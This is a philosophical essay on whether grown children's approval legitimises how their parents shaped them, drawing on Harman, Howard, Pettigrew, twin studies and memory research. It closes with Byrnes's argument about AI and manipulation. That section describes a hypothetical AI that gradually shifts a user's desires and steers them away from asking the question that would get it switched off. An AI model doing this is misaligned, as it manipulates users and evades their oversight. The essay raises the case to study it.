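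Harman thinks the later gladness can be reasonable. At thirty, the young mother may know that her life would have gone better if she had waited to have a child, and still prefer having had her son, because she loves him. At fourteen, she had no son to love, so the same preference would have been unreasonable. She hasn't learned anything since then that shows she chose well.

Harman thinks that people can't defer to their later preferences as they might defer to their later beliefs. What it is reasonable to prefer about a past event changes because people come to love particular people and to have particular characters, whereas the truth about the event, which beliefs are supposed to match, stays the same.

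On her account, being glad later is usually evidence of a good choice, because people are usually glad that things went better. She says this evidence can be defeated, for example, if the gladness is unreasonable or rests on misleading information. It can also be defeated if the gladness comes from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

The last of these is a problem for nearly every important decision in an upbringing. A grown daughter finds it hard to identify with the person a different childhood would have produced, so she would probably have approved of many other upbringings too. Howard objects that if Harman is right, "you'll be glad I did it" can justify an early bedtime, but not piano lessons or anything else that helps form a child's identity, which is where parents most want to use the argument.

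### The clown's legs

Howard also differs from Harman in asking whether an action is a permissible way to treat a particular child, rather than what a person should do, all things considered. Parents may permissibly do less than the best they could for her, since they have jobs, friends and other children to think about.

The test case comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family went on French television to explain why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that people nowadays would disapprove of that.

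His father could well have predicted this gratitude, especially if the father had been shaped the same way by his own father. But it is hard to believe that being able to predict it made the shaping permissible. The old man knows what happened to him and loves his work, so he isn't obviously confused.

Howard's explanation draws on Jon Elster's account of *adaptive preferences*. People form these preferences unknowingly when their options shrink, and come to want what they can still have. The father broke his son's legs to narrow his options. The son may later be glad because clowning is wonderful, or because he has come to accept something he can't change, and the father can't tell in advance which it will be. Howard argues that even a father who thinks clowning is the best life in the world has to admit this.

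The father also considered only one future. Howard would fix this by considering the attitudes the child would have in all the relevant possible futures. If the father leaves his son's legs alone, the son will be glad of that too, and there will be no similar reason to doubt his gladness. The father should therefore leave the legs alone, because only in that future can he rely on his son's approval.

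Howard doesn't ask in which future the son would be *more* glad, because the choice itself changes the values the son would use to judge. The comparison is easiest when you would regret one of the options. If you would be glad to have sung at a karaoke night and sorry to have sat it out, you have a good reason to sing. In other cases, the comparison gives you no reason to choose either option. For example, Milo, the bored boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out.

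The deaf boy presents the opposite problem, since he could reasonably be glad with or without the implant. Harman thinks his parents should choose it because deafness, in her view, limits a life more than it enriches it. Howard doubts this, but they agree that the boy's being glad either way doesn't show that both choices are fine. Some Deaf advocates accept that a child with an implant may grow up glad of it, but still think early implants do children a disservice. Howard concludes that when a child would approve of whichever choice was made, parents have to keep deliberating on other grounds.

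In many disputes about upbringing, the grown child might approve either way. A girl may be content at thirty whether her parents raised her as a Catholic or without religion, so comparing her attitudes in the two cases doesn't help them. Even in the clown's case, both possible sons approve, and Howard decides between them by judging that one may only be making the best of things. That judgement depends on a view about which lost options matter. Parents who have a child practise the violin for four hours a day also narrow her future on purpose, yet few people would dismiss her later love of music as an adaptation to the options she lost.

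### As judged by themselves

Governments have a similar problem when they use nudges, which change how people see a choice without removing any options. A cafeteria might list the healthy dishes first because people tend to pick what they see first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the idea famous, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves".

As Pettigrew (2023) describes it in *Nudging for changing selves*, this test is whether the person would assent to the nudge after it has happened if she had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and reasoning power, and no irrational habits of thought. Approval under these conditions is a form of *idealised endorsement*. Nobody has to ask her, and those conditions are impossible to create. The test works well for a man who wants to be healthy but gives in to cake when he is hungry, because a nudge away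 from the cake serves an aim he already had.

The test works less well when the nudge changes a person's aims. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that it gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people may be happy whichever way they choose. In Pettigrew's main example, a man prefers to stay child-free, but the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, but only because it gave him the values by which he judges it.

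Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, object that people's later approval can be used to justify manipulation. They discuss a proposal that cafeterias use smaller plates because large ones bias people toward taking too much. Diners were just as satisfied with small plates, which seemed to support the change. But people also judge how much is normal to eat by the size of the plate, so the small plates may have introduced a bias instead of removing one. Nobody had established what the diners wanted before the change. Parents who point to a contented child as proof that they did nothing wrong may be making the same mistake.

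Requiring people's assent both before and after a nudge would rule out nudging the man who wanted to stay child-free, because he would have refused beforehand. Pettigrew replies with the case of a second man, who slightly prefers parenthood at both times but would value his life far less once he became a parent. He would assent both times, yet it seems wrong to nudge him into parenthood.

### Weighing earlier and later selves

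Pettigrew's solution treats a person as a series of selves, one for each time in their life. The present self chooses on behalf of all of them, much as a government chooses for citizens with different values. Each self assigns a value to each possible life as a whole. To decide, the person gives each self a weight and takes the weighted average of the values the selves assign to each life.

He is partly free to set the weights himself. He ought to give every self some weight, unless he finds its values morally abhorrent. Beyond that, he may favour his present self, or the future selves in whom he recognises himself. Pettigrew illustrates the method with these values:

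| | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If either man stays child-free, his values don't change. Pettigrew supposes that each gives his present self a weight of 3/4 and his future self 1/4. For the happy parent, adopting scores (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38. Staying child-free scores 12, because he would value that life at 12 throughout and never become the later self who values it at only 4. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99, and staying child-free scores 120.

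On the new test, a nudge is legitimate only if these averages favour it both before and after. The unhappy parent's nudge fails, as it should. The happy parent's nudge passes, even though Pettigrew introduced it as a case where the original test seemed to give the wrong answer. He can reply that it passes only because the man himself gives his future self that much weight. But very little weight is needed, since with these numbers adopting comes out ahead whenever the future self's weight is more than 1/30.

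### Why this is harder with children

Pettigrew designed his test for governments and adults, and it is harder to apply to upbringing. A man deciding whether to adopt a child has decades of values to weigh against the ones he would acquire. A two-year-old has strong feelings about her toy rabbit and her bath, but no views about God, ambition or family loyalty. On those questions she has no earlier values to weigh, so the result depends entirely on the values of her later selves, which her parents will have helped to shape.

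Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge adults who haven't yet made up their minds towards ends they would have set for themselves on reflection. If it goes further, he thinks it abuses its power by shaping people's ends for them. It is doubtful whether a toddler has any such ends, because what she would choose on reflection depends on how she learns to reflect, and her parents are teaching her that too.

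Pettigrew's worry about power applies to parents at least as strongly as to governments. But parents can't avoid influencing a two-year-old the way a government can avoid nudging people into parenthood. They can only choose how much freedom to give her. The test becomes more useful as she gets older. By thirteen, when her parents might consider sending her away to a specialist maths school, she has friends, interests and opinions that they can weigh against what she might think at twenty.

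The other difficulty is that an influence can score higher simply by creating very intense values. Suppose the parents of a five-year-old could raise her to live a relaxed life or to devote herself passionately to a political movement. At five, she values the relaxed life at 40, because it leaves time to play, and the life of devotion at 10. At thirty, she would value the relaxed life at 60 if she had lived it, and the life of devotion at 200 if she had lived that. With Pettigrew's weights, the relaxed life scores 45 and the life of devotion scores 57.5. Her parents would get the higher score by making her care more intensely, even if the movement left her poor and friendless.

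Harman gives a good reason not to treat the intensity of a later preference as evidence that the choice was right. She imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. If Mary has a fifth, all of them will be considerably worse off. But she will love the baby, and will be more intensely glad she had it than she would ever have been that she stopped at four. She still shouldn't have a fifth child. Love produces stronger preferences than prudence does, whether or not it leads to the better choice.

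Counting how intensely each self values things rewards parents for producing zeal. One could avoid this by rescaling the numbers so that every self's values run from 0 to 1, and fierce devotion counts no more than mild contentment. But rescaling would also hide the problem in the unhappy parent's case, which is that he ends up valuing his life so little.

### Four repairs

Idealised endorsement, the most familiar way to improve on simple approval, deals well with deception. A man who believes his mother abandoned the family may be grateful to his father for raising him alone. If he learns that she wrote every week and that his father burned the letters, much of his gratitude will probably disappear. His earlier approval didn't justify what his father did, because he didn't know about the letters.

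But the clown knows exactly what his father did. The daughter in the earlier example, whose parents lovingly conditioned her until she couldn't lie, might also know exactly what they did. She could study every fact of her childhood for years and still approve. If her attachment to honesty is treated as a bias, someone else has to decide which of her values she may use to judge her upbringing.

Her standards of reasoning raise the same problem. Pettigrew points out that experts disagree about what is irrational, such as how far people may neglect their own futures. He thinks governments should nearly always go by the standards of the person they are nudging. But a grown child learned many of her standards from the parents she is judging. If they taught her to resist doubt as a temptation, she may also resist her doubts about them.

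A second repair requires her to approve of the method as well as the result. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can welcome the money without thinking the decision was justified. Similarly, a woman may be glad she works hard and still think her father was wrong to stop speaking to her whenever her marks were poor. The added requirement is an improvement because manipulation is mainly a matter of method, and it also prevents parents from taking credit for a daughter who turned out well in spite of them.

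But parents can also shape a child's approval of their methods. The clown blesses his father for breaking his legs as well as for his career. On some accounts of autonomy, people's ends are their own if they endorse both the ends and the way they acquired them. Pettigrew notes that the man the government nudged into adopting could pass this test, since he may later approve of the whole process. A girl whose mother went cold whenever she misbehaved may likewise grow up thinking that good mothers discipline children this way.

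The third repair is to look for approval across possible futures. Clayton's version is stricter than Howard's, because the parents' reasons must be acceptable to the child whatever outlook she ends up with. A woman who is now an atheist can accept her parents' reason for teaching her not to hit people, but not their reason for baptising her. Clayton's version therefore gives an answer in cases where Howard's comparison gives none.

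Leaving the choice of religion to the child won't satisfy every adult she might become. A woman who becomes religious at thirty may resent her parents for raising her without prayer. Clayton could reply that they left the choice to her, so she has less to complain about than someone whose parents chose for her. That seems right, but it concerns the strength of her complaint, not whether she approves. Clayton already sets some disapproval aside. He thinks the claim to independence lapses in cases of serious injustice, so a grown fascist has no valid complaint that his parents taught him to respect democracy.

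The last repair is therefore to check whether the child has a reasonable complaint, even if she never makes it. The clown has one even if he blesses his father every day. His father hurt him badly and permanently limited what he could do, for the sake of a career he could have chosen for himself later. The daughter who can't lie can complain that her parents left her unable to find out whether they were wrong. But a man who still resents half an hour of piano a week may have no reasonable complaint if his parents were kind about it and let him stop at twelve.

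This version handles the examples best, and it also covers a child who never grows up to judge the shaping. But it needs an independent account of what children can claim from their parents, such as Tillson's, and parents who disagree about that will disagree about which complaints are reasonable. On this version, the grown child's approval doesn't make the shaping legitimate, though it can be evidence that it was.

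A grown child's approval is weak evidence of a good upbringing if people often approve of bad ones too. Suppose that 95 in 100 people approve if their parents raised them well, and 80 in 100 approve even if their parents manipulated them badly. Approval then multiplies the odds of a good upbringing by only about 1.2 (95 divided by 80), while disapproval multiplies the odds of a bad one by 4 (20 divided by 5). These figures are invented, and surveys of approval can't supply real ones without an independent measure of which upbringings were good. But whenever shaping tends to produce approval, disapproval is more informative. Approval is better evidence when the grown child knows what her parents did, has lived among people who think her parents were wrong, and could criticize them without losing the relationship.

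## What do grown children keep of their upbringing, and do they approve of it?

How much a grown child's approval of her upbringing should count depends partly on how hard it is to reject what her parents taught her. If many children reject what they were taught, those who keep it and approve of it could at least have rejected it too.

Religion is the easiest place to check, because researchers can ask people which religion they grew up in and which one they have now.

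### Who keeps a childhood religion?

In the Pew Research Center report *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) found that 56 percent of American adults still identify with their childhood religion and 35 percent have changed. The other 9 percent grew up without a religion and still have none. These figures somewhat understate how much people switch, since a Methodist who becomes a Baptist doesn't count as having changed religion.

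A secular upbringing lasts about as well as a religious one. Of people who grew up with no religion, 73 percent still have none, while 70 percent of those who grew up Protestant are still Protestant, and 57 percent of those who grew up Catholic are still Catholic.

Among people who describe their childhood experience of religion as mostly positive, 84 percent have kept the religion they were raised in, compared with 24 percent of those who describe it as mostly negative. But Alper and colleagues warn that people who leave may come to remember their religious childhood more negatively, much as students who have fallen out with their parents may remember more of their parents' lies. In the most religious homes, where families typically prayed and went to services often, 82 percent of the children kept the religion, compared with 47 percent in the least religious. Later feelings about religion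 probably distort these answers less, because it is easier to remember whether you went to services than whether you liked them.

Identifying with a religion is also easier than practising it. Christianity Daily describes a 2026 report in which 26 percent of adults from weekly churchgoing families attended church regularly, compared with 12 percent of other adults. Those from weekly churchgoing families were about twice as likely to attend regularly, but about three-quarters of them did not.

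Of the Americans who went from a religion to none, 53 percent say they left before they were 18. The worry that a dependent child can't really disagree with her parents may apply to a six-year-old, but many teenagers evidently do disagree, even if some kept quiet about it at the time.

Among those who stayed in their childhood religion, 64 percent say believing its teachings is a very or extremely important reason, and only 39 percent say the same of its familiarity. Familiarity may still have influenced what they believe. A woman who believes what her Hindu parents taught her may have good reasons for it, but if Baptists had raised her, she would probably have different beliefs and reasons for those.

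### Separating genes from the home

Religious parents pass on their genes as well as their religious teaching, so a resemblance between parent and child doesn't show that the upbringing caused it. Comparing twins is one way to separate the two influences. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, but both kinds grow up in the same home at the same time. If only the home made twins alike, fraternal twins would resemble each other as much as identical twins do.

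Koenig, McGue and Iacono (2008), in *Stability and Change in Religiousness During Emerging Adulthood*, studied female twins from Minnesota, one group at ages 14 and 18 and another at 20 and 25. They scored each twin's religiousness from nine questions about matters such as prayer, churchgoing and the importance of religion in daily life. At 18, the scores correlated at 0.78 for identical twins and 0.69 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a rough estimate of the genetic share of the variation between people, here 0.18. The rest of the identical twins' correlation, 0.60, is attributed to their shared environment. The remaining 0.22 covers whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

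A fuller statistical model gave these estimates:

| Age | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 18 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The homes these girls came from accounted for about three-quarters of the differences in how religious they were at 14, but less than a third at 25. The estimate for age 25 is imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

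The usual explanation for why genes matter more once people are grown up is that young adults choose surroundings that suit their inherited traits. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* sets out this explanation for political activity. Two sisters may both go to church at 14 because their parents drive them there. At 20, one keeps going because she loves singing in the choir, while the other, who was always bored, stops.

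These numbers describe differences between people, so they don't measure the effect of anything that all the parents do. If every family in Minnesota taught its daughters not to steal, the home would explain none of the differences in the daughters' attitudes to theft, even though the parents had taught all of them. Around 85 percent of the twins called themselves Christian at each age, and the study doesn't address why they were Christian rather than Hindu. Parents probably have their largest influence on that sort of question.

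Twin studies also assume that parents and friends don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the result. For example, if identical twins share more friends, some of what looks genetic is environmental.

Adoption studies don't need that assumption. An adopted child's birth parents provide her genes and the pregnancy, and her adoptive parents provide her home. *It Runs in the Family* used this separation to study which Swedish adoptees stood for political office, and found that influences after birth mattered as much as those before it. The best evidence on attitudes is *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, which covered 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. Parents had passed on most of the seven attitudes studied both through their genes and in other ways. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness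 and social liberalism, while the home mattered most for egalitarianism and political orientation.

### After the children leave home

Political attitudes seem to follow roughly the same course as religiousness did in Minnesota. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, found no genetic influence before adulthood, while the family's influence grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home. A later analysis of about 12,000 twin pairs attributed 18 percent of the variation in political beliefs to the shared environment and 40 percent to genes.

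The home's influence doesn't fade everywhere, though. Hvidtjørn, Petersen and colleagues (2013) surveyed Danish twins aged roughly 20 to 40 for *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society*. Fraternal twins were nearly as alike as identical ones on most questions about religion, which points to a large and lasting effect of shared environment. Genes mattered more for private matters, such as praying and believing in God, than for churchgoing. Fewer than half of the twins who received the survey answered these questions, and twins who agree about religion may have been more likely to reply. But the paper also describes an Australian study in which shared environment accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in churchgoing among twins over 50.

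*Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences* (Petrova, 2026), a German study of 1,440 twin families, reports that the environment twins share had almost no separate effect on their political outlook at 15, but a considerable one at 21 and 27. This may have little to do with parents, since twins of that age talk to each other about politics and often have the same friends. Many of the differences between the age groups were also too small to be statistically significant. The clearer result was that upbringing was strongly connected with authoritarianism, meaning a preference for obedience and convention, but hardly at all with believing that one's own group should dominate others. Parents who value obedience tend to marry each other and teach it to their children at home.

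The early effects of an upbringing can last even where parents' direct influence shrinks. *Tracing the Religious Life Course in an American Baby-Boom Cohort* followed 385 people who were between 16 and 26 in 1971. Those with intensely religious parents were still more religious than the others in old age, apparently because they had been more religious in youth and middle age. They also inherited their parents' genes, so upbringing may not explain all of the difference.

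Ordinary parents therefore seem to have a real but limited influence on what their grown children think. When a woman of 40 approves of her religious upbringing, her approval isn't just a product of it, because many people with a similar upbringing have come to disagree. The studies are less reassuring about extreme cases, because almost none of the people in them had a childhood like Émile's, whose tutor arranged everything around him. Their independence is weak evidence of how independent he would have been.

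### Approving of being smacked

People can also keep beliefs from their upbringing about how children should be raised. Physical punishment is a useful test of whether people's approval of how they were raised is evidence that the method was good, because there is little reason to think that it does children any lasting good. If approval were a reliable sign of a good method, people who were smacked as children should be no more in favour of smacking than anyone else.

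People who were spanked as children tend to approve of spanking more than people who weren't. Kirby Deater-Deckard, Jennifer Lansford and colleagues followed children for eight years and reported in 2003 that teenagers whose mothers had spanked them approved of it more than those whose mothers hadn't, regardless of how often they had been spanked. The pattern didn't hold for teenagers whose parents had physically abused them. In a 2007 survey of 1,000 adults in Quebec by Marie-Hélène Gagné and colleagues, most endorsed spanking even though they recognised that it could do harm. Adults who remembered being spanked were more in favour of it, while those who had suffered more severe violence were less in favour.

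This has several possible explanations. People whose parents smacked them may know from experience that it wasn't so bad. They may have picked up their parents' views on discipline along with their other views, or inherited a temperament that favours strictness. Or they may not want to think badly of a mother they love. Only the first explanation makes their approval evidence in favour of smacking, and even then they have no childhood without smacking to compare with their own.

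It looks very much like Howard's problem of the child who would approve either way. A boy whose parents smack him is more likely to grow up thinking that smacking is fine, and if they don't, he is more likely to grow up thinking that parents can do without it. His parents can't use either prediction to decide what to do. (Approving of smacking in general is also not quite the same as being glad that one's own parents did it, though people who defend it often appeal to their own childhoods.)

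Still, approval didn't simply rise with the amount of violence. The clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs seems unusual, and most people don't come to approve of whatever their parents did to them. Widespread approval of a method may therefore be some evidence that it isn't terrible, but it is much weaker evidence that the method is good, or even harmless.

### Autistic adults on behaviour analysis

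Many autistic adults who received applied behaviour analysis, a reward-based therapy, as children don't approve of it. In 2018 Henny Kupferstein published an online survey with 460 responses from autistic adults and from people caring for autistic children. Among those who had been through the therapy, 46 percent reported enough symptoms to meet the threshold for post-traumatic stress disorder. They were 86 percent more likely to meet it than those who hadn't been through the therapy.

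Behaviour analyst Justin Leaf and his fellow behaviour analysts criticised the survey's methods, including how it recruited people and worded its questions. They have a point. An open invitation online tends to spread through groups where people already discuss the therapy, and people with a grievance are more likely to reply than those with vague, pleasant memories. Caregivers answered for the children, so some responses were second-hand. Symptoms of trauma can also have other causes, such as bullying, which autistic children often suffer.

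Interviews give a better idea of what people object to. Owen McGill and Anna Robinson interviewed ten autistic adults about the therapy for a 2021 study and heard mostly about harm. The seven Laura Anderson interviewed for a 2023 study thought the therapy unethical. They described traumatic memories and lasting bad effects, though also some benefits.

A study of seventeen volunteers can't show what share of people disapprove, and neither can a survey that anyone may answer. Both are also likely to miss some people's views. Many children have the therapy before they are five and later remember little of it, and adults who speak very little are hard to interview. Practitioners would say that these adults are often the people who needed the therapy most. Some of them might be grateful for it, and others might be angrier than anyone who took part.

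The interviews can supply complaints for other people to assess. Suppose a man says that years of rewards for looking people in the eye taught him to ignore his own discomfort, and that he later found it hard to refuse things he didn't want. We can see that this is a serious objection, and how the training could have had that effect, without knowing how many others feel the same.

### How well do adults remember their childhoods?

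People's approval or disapproval of their upbringing is weaker evidence if they misremember what happened. The two best comparisons of memories with earlier records seem at first to disagree.

David and Linda Bell compared descriptions of family life that people gave in adolescence and again 25 years later, in middle age. According to *Losing a parent to cancer as a teenager*, which summarises this kind of comparison, the earlier and later reports agreed well about emotional aspects of family life, such as closeness.

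*Convergent and Discriminant Validity of Retrospective Assessments* is less encouraging. About 800 people described at 26 how emotionally available their mothers and fathers had been. Researchers had followed them since infancy and compared these memories with observers' records and with earlier reports from the parents and the children themselves. The observers' records accounted for only 1 to 5 percent of the variation in the memories, a correlation of at most about 0.22. The parents' reports accounted for no more. The children's own reports accounted for 24 to 25 percent, a correlation of about 0.5.

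This probably explains most of the apparent disagreement. Adults' accounts of their upbringing agree fairly well with what they said when they were young, but not with what other people saw. The adults may still be right. An observer who visits a few times can easily miss a mother's habit of going quiet whenever her son disappoints her, while the son may have noticed it every week. But a gloomy child may also see coldness that isn't there, and still remember it at 26.

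The same study has a more troubling result for later endorsement. Depressive symptoms and family closeness at 26 accounted for 39 to 40 percent of the variation in the memories, while all the childhood measures together accounted for 26 percent. Some of that overlap is legitimate, since a good childhood can lead to a close family later. But a woman asked whether her parents raised her well may largely be describing how she gets along with them now. If her father apologises to her at 30 and they become friends, she may well remember her childhood as warmer than she did before.

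### Is a complaint better evidence than approval?

Research on abuse partly tests the idea that grown children's disapproval of their upbringing is more informative than their approval. People who say their parents abused them are making close to the strongest complaint a child can have, and researchers can sometimes compare what they say with records from the time.

*Adult retrospective report of child abuse and prospective indicators of childhood harm* compared adults' reports of abuse with their childhood records in a large group of people whom researchers had followed from birth. Of the adults who reported abuse, 52.4 percent had some sign of a harmful environment in their records, compared with 35.6 percent of the others. The odds of having such a sign were therefore about twice as high for those who reported abuse. The link was stronger for people with several signs of harm. Depression,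 which might have made people's memories more negative, made almost no difference to the link.

Nearly half of the adults who reported abuse had nothing in their records, but that may only mean that nobody noticed, since families hide abuse and these records covered conditions linked to it, not the abuse itself. More than a third of the people who made no complaint had grown up with some sign of harm. *Intergenerational transmission of child maltreatment using a multi-informant multi-generation family design* likewise reports that people rarely claim maltreatment that didn't happen, but do leave out real maltreatment because they deny it or have forgotten it. So a grown child's lack of complaint is weak evidence that her parents treated her well.

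People also seem to remember specific, serious events better than most other things. In a South African study, *An analysis of retrospective and repeat prospective reports of adverse childhood experiences*, young adults' memories mostly agreed poorly with what their caregivers had reported during the children's first 11 years. But agreement was high for physical and sexual abuse and for violence between adults at home. Some of the disagreement on other matters is unsurprising, because children may not know that a parent was in debt or in trouble with the law, and the caregivers' reports didn't cover the teenage years.

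For serious wrongs, grown children's disapproval is usually stronger evidence than their approval. People have little to gain from inventing such a complaint, and they often risk a relationship by making it. The evidence is stronger still when the complaint is about something specific, such as letters a father burned, and when the person making it gets on well with her parents and would rather not believe it.

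Manipulation is mostly subtler, and disapproval then has less of an advantage as evidence. A grown son who says that his mother made her love depend on his marks is describing sighs and silences that nobody wrote down. The study of 26-year-olds found that memories of this sort depend heavily on present mood and closeness, so neither his complaint nor his sister's fond recollection of the same mother settles what she did. His complaint does suggest what an outsider could ask, such as whether she was as warm on the days when he failed, and his sister may be able to answer that even though she has no complaint.

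## Is there still a difference between guiding and manipulating when one side can predict the other?

Parents have only limited success in determining what their children will believe at forty. But suppose an adviser could predict how a woman would respond to anything he might tell her. He would know which facts would lead her to leave her church and which would lead her to stay, so by choosing what to tell her, he would also be choosing whether she left. It is hard to see how he could advise her without manipulating her.

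Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses this problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He works on hypothetical future AI systems that learn and form motives roughly as a human brain does, and he wants to give them an aversion to manipulating people. He wants a definition of manipulation precise enough to hold up when the AI is far more capable than its users, but he doubts one exists.

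### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes starts by observing that we can't predict in detail what other people will do, and that we tend to treat this as a fact about them rather than a gap in our knowledge. When a woman picks up her coffee, we don't know exactly how her hand will move, but we expect the coffee to reach her mouth, so we say she wants it. We usually stop explaining there, as if nothing had caused her to want it. If we learn that a hormone from her empty stomach made her want food, her choice to eat seems a little less her own.

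People think about manipulation in the same way. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the act back to what Bob wanted, not to what you wanted. *Manipulating morality*, by Phillips and Shaw, provides some experimental support for this, finding that people blame a wrongdoer less when someone else set up the situation intending that very act.

Everyone's wishes have causes, such as biology, upbringing and what people tell them. We can mostly ignore these causes because we know so little about them. Someone who could model you in detail couldn't ignore them, and would see your deepest wishes as results of things they could change. Byrnes compares this person to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who doesn't wonder whether they are letting the rocks be themselves. He argues that the better one party can model another, the less sense it makes to ask whether the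 other is choosing freely or being manipulated.

Byrnes expects a very capable AI to end up with concepts that fit the world closely, so an aversion to "manipulation" might not restrain it. People who are good at changing what others want tend to call it inspiration or leadership. An AI with its own goal could likewise gradually shift what people approve of and consider each step helpful advice.

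Experiments have tested his claim about how people think. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, found that most people don't think perfect prediction threatens free will unless it also suggests manipulation. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, reused two of their stories. In one, neuroscientists who can predict every decision from brain activity correctly predict Jill's vote. In the other, they manipulate her into voting for a different candidate. Among readers of the first story, 94 percent said Jill voted freely, while everyone who read the second said she didn't.

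This looks bad for Byrnes, because people seem to tell prediction from manipulation easily. But of those who said Jill's predicted vote was free, 69 percent also said she could have voted for someone else after the brain activity that revealed her choice, which contradicts the story. Many people seem to have judged Jill free because they didn't fully believe the prediction, as Byrnes would expect. The neuroscientists in the first story also only watch her, and neither story covers an AI that talks to people and so influences them as well as predicting them.

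### Three definitions Byrnes rejects

The AI safety researcher Max Harms suggested penalising an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would be if the AI did nothing. He offered this only as a stopgap, since it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that a plain fact can change what someone wants. Harms replied that the penalty should apply to changes in a person's values, not their plans. Under this rule, an AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them harrowing stories. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he doesn't know how to build this distinction into the kind of AI he has in mind.

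Harms's comparison makes some sense for an adult with settled values, but very little for a small child. If her parents did nothing, she would pick up other people's values, and there is no reason to treat those as the ones she ought to have. A father who teaches his daughter not to hit the baby is changing her values on purpose without manipulating her.

Another proposal is that the AI should give people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions well. It also resembles Hohl's view that a parent may argue for a religion but may not try to make sure that the child adopts it. But Byrnes most wants AI to work out important, surprising truths and explain them, and he doubts it could explain them well without caring whether people understood. He wants it to behave like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and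 keeps trying to set them straight. Since people's beliefs affect what they want, an AI that plans how to correct their beliefs is also steering their desires.

One commenter on the essay suggests that the AI could try to help people fully understand the evidence, without aiming for any particular conclusion. A good teacher of comparative religion does something like this. This is probably the best of the proposed solutions, but the AI would still have to decide which subjects to raise, and its predictions, if good, would show which conclusions each was likely to lead to.

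The third proposal is to limit how much the AI changes the world, on the grounds that changing a person's goals usually has large effects. Byrnes replies that good advice can have large effects too. A man whose doctor tells him that his cough is cancer may change everything he does that year. Manipulation can also change very little, as when a trick gets someone to switch toothpaste.

### Replies to Byrnes

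Several commenters on the essay thought Byrnes had given up too soon. One pointed out that deception can be defined without mentioning free will. The deceiver says false or partly true things that predictably give the victim false beliefs, and the victim then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the deceiver's preferences. This definition works however well the deceiver can predict the victim. Byrnes answered that he hadn't meant to base his whole argument on free will, only to show that a precise definition of manipulation may not exist.

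The reply works for deception, but not for everything people call manipulation. Another commenter notes that someone can steer what a listener does by carefully choosing true facts, even though those facts only make her beliefs more accurate.

Another reply is that a blurry distinction can still guide judgement. Some cases are clearly guidance and others are clearly manipulation, and people can decide the rest as they arise. Parents and courts already work with concepts that are just as vague. A user could tell an AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulative, and to report anything that came close.

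A sceptic in the same discussion imagines an AI that wants the world to be full of pink ponies. It never does anything its user would call manipulation at the time, but it chooses its words so that the user gradually comes to want ponies and never asks the question that would have led to it being switched off. An outside observer would call this manipulation. The defender replies that an AI that sincerely wanted to follow the user's instructions would not look for such a route. That may be right, but then it is mainly the AI's motives that protect the user, and the user's own judgement adds little.

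### What parents can show

Parents are good evidence against the suggestion that manipulation is possible only between rough equals, at least where the inequality is one of capacity. A parent who invents a monster in the cellar is manipulating a two-year-old, even though the child can barely reason about monsters.

Parents predict their children's adult views poorly, as the number of people who leave their childhood religion suggests. So the fact that we can sensibly accuse parents of manipulation doesn't show that the accusation would still make sense against someone who could foresee nearly everything.

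Parents predict small things well. A mother may know for certain that her son will leave the playground if she falsely says it is closing, but her certainty doesn't make the lie any less manipulative. In the literature on upbringing, the closest example of a large prediction gap is Rousseau's fictional tutor, who is supposed to foresee every step Émile takes. Most readers find this more manipulative than ordinary parenting. The tutor can also still tell guiding from manipulating, since he knows he is only pretending to be lost in the woods.

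The tutor's pretence would matter even to a reader who thought everything Émile did had a cause. Byrnes could say that readers are just applying their usual picture of free will to Émile, but that doesn't explain why the pretence matters.

A separate question is whether the stronger party would mind manipulating the weaker one. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents a debate about whether people are honest mainly because they might be caught, in which case an AI that nobody could catch would have no reason to be honest. His optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest, and can be influenced by what Jesus or even a cartoon character would think of them. Parents provide some evidence for both sides, since three-year-olds rarely catch a lie, yet most parents seem to lie to them only occasionally. But parents also love their children and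 expect them to grow up and find out, so their restraint is weak evidence about how an AI would behave.

### How well do AI systems persuade people?

A year ago, AI systems seemed to be about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied a good deal with how researchers set up the AI.

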